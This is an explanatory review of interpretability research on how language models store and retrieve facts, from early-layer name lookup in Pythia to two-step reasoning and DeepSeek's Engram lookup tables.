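They then applied the probe to lower layers. It was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. Accuracy was only slightly lower when the input was the name alone, so Pythia looks up the sport even when the text doesn't require it. This fits Google DeepMind's broader finding, in the last post of the series, that early layers specialize, though not completely, in processing recent tokens.

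Most of the attention was unnecessary too, since replacing the output of every attention head from layer 2 upward with its average did little harm. Heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the last name, and the MLPs at that position can then turn the full name into facts.

With both simplifications in place, the MLPs in layers 2–6 identified the sport 85% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Including more layers gradually raised accuracy to 94%, so the researchers could have chosen almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15. Still, most of the lookup was complete after 7 of the 32 layers.

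For athletes with two-token names, the team could also simplify the input to the sum of a first-name vector, a last-name vector and a constant. A probe trained on these sums got the sport right for about half of the athletes it had not seen, probably because some names contain an unusual token that identifies the athlete. For the others, the five MLPs have to combine the two names.

### Detecting a name in one step

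The simplest hypothesis, which the Google DeepMind researchers call single-step detokenization, is that one MLP layer is enough to turn a name into facts. Many neurons would each test the raw tokens jointly and output everything the model knows about the person. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but if each neuron covers a different set of athletes, the errors largely cancel and the correct facts add up.

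If the hypothesis were true, no MLP would need another's output. The team tested this by replacing what one MLP passed to another with its average over the athletes. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from MLP 2. This suggests that the hypothesis is false but doesn't prove it, because MLP 2 might only make a fixed change to the input, such as doubling the last name's vector, which later MLPs have adapted to during training.

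Under the hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, because the joint test on the name is the same whatever the fact. The researchers found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan and ablated the neurons in MLPs 2–6 one at a time. There was almost no correlation between a neuron's effect on one fact and its effect on another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years. Self-repair could complicate the effects of removing single neurons, but it would also count against the hypothesis, which treats the neurons as independent.

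A more complicated test looked for the neurons that perform the joint test. For any quantity E inside the model, the researchers calculated

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other last name) + E(neither name)

where the last three terms are averages over many names. The excess is zero if the quantity just adds up contributions from the two tokens, and positive if it responds specifically to the pair. By comparing the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function, the team could distinguish a neuron that performs the joint test from one that passes on an earlier result.

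The neurons that write directly to the sport-reading head accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total effect. If single-step detokenization were correct, they would perform nearly all of the joint tests themselves. The researchers made many subjective choices in this analysis and warn against relying on it too much. The nine-fact experiment is simpler and is enough to rule out the idea that each neuron retrieves everything about a person at once.

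### Hashing followed by lookup

In computing, a hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs don't give similar outputs. The competing hypothesis is that the earliest of the five MLPs do something like this to names. Michael Jordan and Tim Jordan would then have nearly unrelated vectors, and a neuron in a later MLP could respond to every basketball player without also responding to mixtures of their names. Different neurons could look up different facts, which would explain the nine-fact result.

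Two results contradict pure hashing, which takes no account of what the model knows. A probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Under pure hashing, it should have stayed flat through the hashing layers and jumped when lookup began. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes than for unknown combinations of names, which pure hashing would treat alike.

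Another prediction, that MLPs hash first and last names together, held up better. If an MLP only added separate contributions from the first and last names, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If it hashed the names completely, the second average would be as far from the first as the average for two arbitrary unknown names. Most of Pythia's MLPs were 60–70% of the way to complete hashing. With their weights shuffled, the figure was only 20–40%, so training has evidently made these layers better at hashing.

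Neuron 6045 in layer 5 also seems to take part in the lookup. It separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with an average increased the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies information about baseball that earlier layers have written, but removing the directions that carried this signal lowered its AUROC only to 0.83. It also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

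The researchers were left with a partial version of the hypothesis, in which early MLPs mostly hash names but also begin to retrieve facts, and later MLPs strengthen the result. This fits the evidence but is so flexible that they could hardly find a way to falsify it. In one experiment, they removed from each athlete's vector the part in the span of the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron still scored about 0.60, which seemed to show that it used information unique to each athlete. They later realized that a noisy "plays baseball" signal shared by all the players could also survive this removal.

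### Why they stopped short of the neurons

Nanda and colleagues consider their attempt at a neuron-level explanation mostly a failure. Their best guess is that a network that memorizes thousands of close to arbitrary facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, may contain no rule or meaningful intermediate step to find. They also trained a toy network to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, and it was no easier to interpret, even though they knew all the data.

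Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a "multi-token embedding". Researchers study what a token's embedding represents without asking why it contains those particular numbers. They could likewise study the facts they can read from a name's vector without explaining how the model computed it. This seems reasonable if, as Nanda and colleagues expect, most of the computation that matters for alignment happens in the middle and late layers. But an attempt to explain a model completely from its weights would then leave much of what the early layers do unexplained.

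### How many facts an MLP can hold

Researchers can build an MLP that stores a known set of facts instead of analyzing a trained one. Each fact links an input vector, such as the one for "France", to an output vector, such as the one for "Paris". Choosing one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits, so F facts require F log₂ F bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, any design needs at least a constant times F log F parameters.

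Storing a fact with a million possible answers takes about 20 bits. An MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has about 52 million parameters, so if each parameter held two bits, the layer could store at most about five million such facts. The sports of 1,500 athletes take fewer than 2,400 bits, because there are only three possible answers. The athlete task alone would use almost none of Pythia's capacity, so any need for compression must come from everything else the model has to store.

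Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, built an MLP whose size grows at the optimal rate for some sets of vectors. That rate is F log F, where F is the number of facts stored. As they explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, the first part of the MLP turns each input into a short code with about log F entries, and the second part expands the code into the answer's vector. An MLP of a given size can store fewer facts when the answers' vectors are closer together, because similar answers are harder to distinguish.

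A newer construction helps to explain the ambiguous results from Pythia. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat an MLP as a memory that compares its input x with every stored name k_i and returns a weighted sum of the answers v_i:

output = similarity(k_1, x) v_1 + similarity(k_2, x) v_2 + ...

Suppose the memory stores "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Each name's vector is the sum of two perpendicular token vectors, scaled to length 1. The table shows the total weight on "basketball" for two inputs.

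| Input | Similarity is the dot product | Similarity is the squared dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

Ordinary dot products don't distinguish the player from the mixture in the memory, but squared ones do. Garcia and colleagues show that a gated MLP, the type in many recent models, can approximate the squared version by multiplying pairs of neuron inputs. One layer can therefore make similar names less alike and look up their answers at the same time. Pythia's MLPs aren't gated, but they are also nonlinear. If they combine the two operations in a similar way, that could explain why the researchers found no clear boundary between hashing and lookup.

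Storing many facts creates interference, because an input partly matches the wrong names as well. Garcia and colleagues measure how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the closest wrong one. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, this margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of hidden neurons, d is the length of the input vector and C is a constant. The number of parameters is proportional to m × d, so the formula gives the optimal rate again. Crowded inputs need more parameters, and names that share tokens are presumably crowded.

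An MLP inside a transformer needs more than a barely positive margin, because attention gives it a slightly noisy version of the name, and the noise increases with the number of irrelevant tokens around the name. Dugan and colleagues found a related tradeoff. When they spaced the answers further apart, the MLP could store more facts, but transformers had more trouble learning to use it.

Trained MLPs remain more efficient than any of these designs. Garcia and colleagues' best design needed 6–10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same facts, while an earlier construction needed 10–104 times as many as theirs. The tests inside transformers used single-layer models and synthetic facts. They show that one MLP can store facts efficiently and supply them to a transformer, but not that Pythia uses the same method.

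### Combining the name with the question

Once the name's vector contains an athlete's sport, country and team, later layers have to select the right fact. Geva and colleagues describe the question as a query that extracts one fact. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that selection in Pythia 2.8B is less precise than that. Several components each add to the scores of a range of plausible answers, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

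For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend mainly to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". If each contribution were worth 2 points, "Italy" would have 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" would have 2 each. A third type of head does both, and MLPs at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of many answers of the right kind.

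Heads that attend to the subject often retrieve facts irrelevant to the question. A head that extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name still does so when the prompt is about his country. Heads that attend to the question raise the scores of much the same answers whatever the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest of these heads with activations from prompts about other subjects, average performance did not fall. They saw signs that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their prompts were short and handwritten, and they counted the model as correct if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens.

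Researchers at Anthropic later found two similar paths in an 18-layer research model. In the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one path ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports, and the other ran from his name to basketball. Suppressing features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path. One feature in layer 1 already responded to the pair "Michael Jordan", although many less specific features also contributed.

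An additive mechanism can produce a plausible answer even when the lookup fails. Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about him. In a chat, it declined to guess. The Anthropic researchers traced this refusal to "can't answer" features, which are active by default unless features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. MLP 1 in Pythia may be an early counterpart, since it contributed little to identifying the sport but affected whether the sport-reading heads attended to the name.

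### Looking up digits at the end of a sum

Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a useful test of whether lookup happens only in early layers, with later layers just selecting from the results, as the handling of names might suggest. Anthropic researchers represented the model's MLPs as sparse features and traced how those features influenced one another in the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They found features that work like entries in an addition table, with no carrying from column to column.

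One path calculates the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. Of the numbers close to 92, only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together give the correct answer.

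The model needs the lookup features for the same reason it can't detect basketball players with one neuron. A feature for "the sum is 5" that reads the two numbers directly and activates for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also activate for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The model can avoid this by first recognizing particular pairs of numbers and then grouping the pairs with the same sum.

Interventions mostly confirmed this account of the paths, though it is incomplete. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91.

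These lookup features act at the "=" token, after attention has brought in information about both numbers. An athlete's sport, by contrast, becomes available at the last token of the name, before the model has read the question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the depth of the digit lookup is less certain than its token position. The lookup must come after attention has moved the numbers and before the features for the sum, and almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the very last layers. In other models, researchers have found that middle-layer attention heads carry the numbers to the last token and late MLPs complete the calculation.

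The same lookup feature also appears in text with no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict that the year was 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the last digit again comes from 9 + 6. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Other features supplied information about when the journal began, which the model needed before it could look up the last digit.

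## Two-step questions, where the first fact must be found early enough

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two stored facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and he was married to Yoko Ono. The prompt doesn't mention Lennon. If early layers look up facts about names, they can't find Lennon's wife until the model has identified Lennon, and by then the computation may have passed those layers.

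Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that models sometimes know both facts but fail a two-step question because they find the first fact too late. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and studied six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. If a model still gave the right answer after they removed part of the question, such as "Imagine" or "the performer of", they discarded the question because the model could be guessing. They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing each fact separately.

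### One question, layer by layer

Biran and colleagues tested whether a vector represented John Lennon by inserting it into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and letting the model continue. If the model wrote about Lennon, they counted him as readable from that vector. The table shows the steps for a question of this kind in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers (apparently counted from 0). The layer numbers are averages over the correctly answered questions in which the researchers could detect each step.

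| What happens | Token | Average layer |
|---|---|---|
| The linking person (Lennon) becomes readable | "Imagine" | 8.9 |
| Information from "Imagine" reaches the end of the question | "is" | 12.8 |
| The answer (Yoko Ono) becomes readable | "is" | 16.2 |
| An MLP's output first favors the answer over every other token | "is" | 25.2 |

When a question names Lennon directly, early MLPs can add facts about him to the vector at his name. In the two-step question, nothing represents Lennon until about layer 9, so only later layers can look up his wife. Biran and colleagues hypothesize that some of those layers don't hold the second fact, or that the model runs out of layers before it can use that fact.

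They also report that the linking person generally becomes readable at a later layer when the model answers incorrectly. The evidence is mixed. The average layer was later in four of the six models, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 of 32, compared with 8.9 for correct answers), but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

### Feeding a later vector back

If the second lookup fails because it starts too late, running a later layer's output through the earlier layers again should help. Biran and colleagues did this with a method they call back-patching. They recorded the vector at one token after a later layer, ran the same question again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same token. The model then continued as usual.

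Applying it at "Imagine" repaired 32–66% of the failures, and applying it at "is" repaired 36–62%. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, the figures were 57% and 58%.

These figures measure back-patching's potential, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 63% of the failures would seem repaired. Real pairs aren't independent, but a model that knows both facts may need only a small disturbance to give the right answer. Back-patching also preserved every answer that was already correct, but this required only one pair to leave each answer correct.

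The pattern of successes is better evidence, because random disturbances would probably not produce it. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at "is" worked best when the vector came from an upper layer and went into a low one. At "Imagine", it never worked when the vector went into a high layer, where little computation remained.

However, back-patching doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is right. It gives the model more layers in which to finish, but it also passes the representation of the linking person through early layers, which may hold facts that later layers lack.

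### Facts that upper layers can't look up

A later experiment separates the two explanations, at least in small models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The training data included every fact by itself, but its two-step questions used only 95% of the facts.

After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even if the first did not. If the second fact was one it had seen only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

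Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single-step questions doesn't teach the upper layers to look anything up. The lower layers have found the answer by layer 5 (counting from 1), and the upper layers only convert it into a prediction. For single-step questions, multiplying the layer 5 vector by one fixed matrix gave almost exactly the final vector. The match was much worse for two-step questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the linking entity with the second relation.

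The researchers then made layers 5–8 share their weights with layers 1–4. This looped model performs as many sequential steps as the original, but its upper half can look up any fact that its lower half can. Accuracy on questions whose second fact had appeared only by itself rose to 97% when the first fact came from the 95%, and to 84% when neither fact did. On natural-language questions, the figures were 79% and 66%.

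Since looping helps without adding depth, the original model's main problem must have been access to the facts rather than a shortage of layers. This problem may be less severe in larger models, because they are trained on most facts in many contexts and could store copies at several depths.

Results from larger models suggest that how a model learned a fact does matter. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training.

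Success also depends on the kind of fact that links the two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about who hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A single success rate for two-step questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions.

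### Writing down the first answer

If the model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, it no longer matters which layer identified him. His name is now part of the input, so its embedding enters the first layer on the next pass, and the early layers can look up facts about him as if the question had named him. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes this as sending the intermediate result through the model's output instead of compressing it into the activations of a single pass. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching for getting correct answers.

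Extra tokens have this effect only if they carry the intermediate result. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that filler tokens, whose content is fixed in advance, add parallel computation but no extra sequential steps. However many filler tokens follow the question, the model can use Lennon's identity only in layers above the one that retrieved it. The paper also concludes that when each step of a task depends on the one before, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens.

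Filler can still help with short chains. In one test, recent models had to immediately answer questions that combined unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. This is consistent with the theory, because two or three steps can fit within a single pass. The extra positions probably give the model more chances to retrieve the same facts in parallel.

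### Newer models that answer immediately

GPT-4 answered only 9.7% of the same two-step questions correctly, so newer models have improved a lot. None did much better than chance on four-step questions.

One variation supports the idea that the difficulty lies in retrieving stored facts partway through the computation. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer than a third of the two-step questions correctly from memory. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, it answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Matching entries in a table is easier, but the questions still required the same number of steps.

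OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains of lookups and improved markedly on other tasks that need several steps in sequence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, the model can solve half of the problems that take a person roughly 15–40 minutes.

A smaller test compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to identify the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. The city was always Belgrade, but most versions of the question described it indirectly. The models made 20 to 50 attempts at each version.

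| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) describes the concern that this design could lead to models whose reasoning people can't read. Looping could explain the improvement by carrying a linking fact found late back to the early layers, as in Zhang and colleagues' small model. But according to 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026), a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation is within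 a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Astra also differs from Sol in more than its architecture, so comparing them can't establish that looping caused the improvement.

### Longer chains can appear out of order

If a model resolves a question one step at a time, each linking fact should become readable before the next. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps, using much the same reading method as Biran and colleagues.

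In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, two-step questions followed the expected order. On average, the linking fact became readable at the subject's name at layer 4.6, and the answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before even the first linking fact, which became readable at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't always work through the steps in order. In their account, early layers retrieve many facts that the context makes likely, possibly including the answer, and later attention heads select among them. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's official language may make "English" likely before the model has identified the country. Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching as strengthening this early retrieval.

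An early readable answer may be only a guess, however, and the model may not rely on it. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced activations with those from a run with noise added to the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing early activations near the end of the question reduced the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, replacing early activations near the end had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. The reversed order was clearest in Llama, so it is weak evidence that Llama reaches its answers without working through the steps.

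### Whether harder questions use more layers

If models solve problems by building one result on another, harder problems should need more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this pattern mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and found little sign of it.

Csordás and colleagues first skipped one layer at a time while the model processed math word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the outputs of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, though it still affected the current prediction. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the choice of the next token.

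They then calculated a depth score for questions with different numbers of steps and for math problems of different difficulty. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l, the score is the average layer number weighted by effect:

depth score = (1 × e_1 + 2 × e_2 + ...) / (e_1 + e_2 + ...)

The score didn't rise with either the number of steps or the difficulty of the problems. It would have risen if the model had relied more on its upper layers for harder problems.

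This is weaker evidence against step-by-step lookup than it seems. The depth score measures effects on later tokens, but in Biran and colleagues' account the second lookup happens at the last token of the question and directly determines the next prediction, so the score could miss much of its effect. In math problems with written solutions, the model can also handle a harder problem by writing more tokens instead of using more layers per token.

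The two studies are also compatible on where in the model the two steps happen. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could read the linking fact from layer 27 on average and the answer from layer 31. Both layers are in the first half, so the model could answer two-step questions one step after the other even if its second half never builds on earlier results.

To find out what deeper models do with their extra layers, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. But a linear map can predict most of an activation vector and still miss a small new computation.

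Standard training may be part of the reason. Csordás and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on math problems, and these did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a model that reused its layers, and in models trained to predict only the answer.

### A more controlled test of adaptive depth

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose difficulty is easier to control. Each prompt is a short family story that requires combining 2 to 10 relationships, such as "Stella is the wife of Kenneth. Gregory is Stella's son", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The answer is always a single token, so the model can't spread the work over several written tokens. The stories contain all the facts, so the task tests whether models can combine information but not whether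 they can retrieve it from memory.

Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters. A few of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, began to favor the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

The researchers used activation patching to study when the models used the information. They changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at one token and layer to see whether the original prediction returned. In longer stories, information about the changed relationship generally moved to other tokens at earlier layers than in shorter stories. It also reached the final token earlier, though not in stories with a wider range of relationships. The models seem to handle longer chains partly by starting to combine information sooner, which the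 depth score wasn't designed to detect.

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task in two ways. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here only in the attention parts. With both methods, the models used more layers to combine information in longer stories. Only the models with all weights updated also reached the answer later for harder stories.

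Models trained with LoRA kept an initial phase in which almost no information about the relationships moved between tokens. Curth and colleagues identify this phase with detokenization. The fully trained models combined relationships at every depth, but they lost their general ability to model language and, unlike the LoRA models, did worse on stories longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model can't easily use its early layers for harder reasoning because it needs them to process ordinary text.

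## Giving a model a lookup table near its first layers

If a general-purpose model needs its early layers to put words and names together, something simpler than a layer might do part of that work. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with a module called Engram, which looks up the last few tokens in a large table and adds the vector stored there to the residual stream. DeepSeek wanted a better model for the same computation, but the experiment also bears on the division of labor. If early layers are spent rebuilding familiar names and phrases, a table that supplies them should leave more layers for everything else.

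Cheng and colleagues use the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" to illustrate the work that a table could replace. The example comes from a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which had the model describe the vector at "Wales" after each layer. Biran and colleagues used much the same method to detect John Lennon.

| Layer | How the model described the vector at "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
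| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The model needed at most six layers to get from a country to a person. It may have needed fewer, because a vector can contain information before this method can read it.

### Looking up the last few tokens

Engram first gives the same number to tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space in front, which usually have separate entries in a tokenizer. This reduces DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, Engram then takes the last two and the last three merged tokens. At "Wales", for example, these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

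The roughly 99,000 merged tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs and about a million billion triples, far too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash function to convert each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in most of the others. The model learns the contents of the rows during training. Engram joins the 16 rows it retrieves into a single vector, e.

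This vector is the same wherever the phrase appears. It may not suit the context, and shared rows can make it partly wrong. Engram therefore multiplies the vector's contribution by a gate:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

output = α W_V e

Here h is the residual stream at the current position, d is its number of entries, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The function norm rescales a vector to length √d (ignoring some learned adjustments), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside σ therefore equals √d times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. In DeepSeek's main experiment, d is 2,560 and √d is about 51. A similarity of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and a similarity of −0.05 gives 0.07, so slight agreement with the context is enough to open the gate. A short convolution mixes in the gated vectors from a few earlier positions, and Engram adds the result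 to the residual stream before the layer's attention runs.

Engram avoids an MLP's difficulty in telling Michael Jordan from mixtures such as Tim Jordan, because the row number depends on the whole sequence. But a sequence has at most three tokens, so the rows for "Princess of Wales" can supply the title but not the person, and the model still has to bring in "Diana" from earlier in the text. Even in DeepSeek's own example, the table could replace little more than the steps up to layer 5.

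### Two models of the same size

Cheng and colleagues trained two 30-layer models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The baseline chooses among 72 experts and the Engram model among 55. The 5.7 billion parameters this saves go into lookup tables at layers 2 and 15 (counting from 1). Both models have 26.7 billion parameters in total and use 3.8 billion per token.

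| Benchmark | Subject | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | Competition math | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its results table shows 3.0.)

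The two tests of factual recall improved least, which would be surprising if the table only stored facts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table also increases the model's effective depth, meaning how many layers' worth of useful sequential computation it performs. The benchmarks alone can't establish that, because a table could help in other ways and the comparison involves one large model of each kind.

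A table can't replace much of the computation, though. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues tried different splits of the spare parameters between experts and tables. Performance was best with 20–25% in the tables and got worse beyond that.

Other companies have had less success with similar tables. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), also replaced experts with table rows while keeping the model's total size fixed. With a quarter of the parameters in the table, the loss fell slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. The score on BBH, where DeepSeek had gained five points, was 65.7 without the table and 65.5 with it.

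Longer training may explain part of the difference. The Qwen team used 300 training tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 in DeepSeek's experiment. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a related table in a 2-billion-parameter model. The table's average advantage was 1.4 points after 35 billion training tokens and 0.4 after 140 billion, although the two averages cover slightly different benchmarks. A table's benefit may come partly from giving the model information sooner in training that it would eventually learn to store elsewhere.

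*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Engram at Baidu. Engram reduced perplexity from 23.2 to 22.3 in a model with 340 million parameters, but made almost no difference in a model with 1 billion (15.57 without it and 15.60 with it), even though the tables added 2 billion parameters. *FactorEngram* seems to have put the tables in the middle layers, so this is not a close test of DeepSeek's design.

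The two studies also got different results on long texts. Cheng and colleagues argue that a table frees attention heads from reading neighboring tokens, so they can find information further away. They compared the baseline with an earlier version of the Engram model that had the same pretraining loss, and gave both the same extra training on long texts. When asked for several facts hidden in 32,000 tokens of text, the Engram model scored 97.0% and the baseline 84.2%. In Yang and colleagues' reproduction, which used 8,000-token texts, Engram lowered accuracy on the hardest retrieval test from 22.1% to 15.0% in the smaller model and from 25.7% to 16.6% in the larger one. The benefit for attention therefore seems to depend on details of the design or training.

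### Whether the table adds depth

Cheng and colleagues offer two measurements in support of greater effective depth. First, they used the logit lens to get a prediction from each layer and compared it with the model's final prediction. The Engram model's layer predictions were closer to its final one, especially in the early layers.

Second, they compared the two models' layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores two layers as similar if inputs with similar vectors in one also have similar vectors in the other. For each layer of the Engram model, they took the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline.

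The averaging exaggerates the shift in the lowest layers. If the closest matches to layer 1 are layers 1–5, the average is about 3 even when the models are identical. This effect can't explain a jump from 5 to 12, but the choice of inputs may explain much of it. Cheng and colleagues measured similarity only at the last tokens of names, where the table should help most, so the result doesn't show that the model is ahead on other tokens.

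The logit-lens result may also have a simpler explanation. A table can store likely next tokens, such as "Wales" after "Princess of". Adding this information at layer 2 would bring the early predictions closer to the final one without reducing the computation needed in later layers.

Even if the model does identify names seven layers sooner, this helps with reasoning only if the model uses the freed layers for it. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the choice of the next token, and spare layers used that way would add little to reasoning. Similarity between layers can't show how the model uses the spare layers, because it measures where two models have similar vectors, not what either model computes next.

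Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing a layer. They trained a 24-layer baseline, a 24-layer model with a lookup table and a 23-layer model with the table. They build the table's row numbers from the model's own vectors instead of from tokens.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SciQ | WinoGrande | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, no table | 43.9 | 24.4 | 68.3 | 52.7 | 68.0 | 51.5 |
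| 24 layers, table | 44.8 | 26.2 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.9 |
| 23 layers, table | 44.8 | 23.0 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 52.1 |

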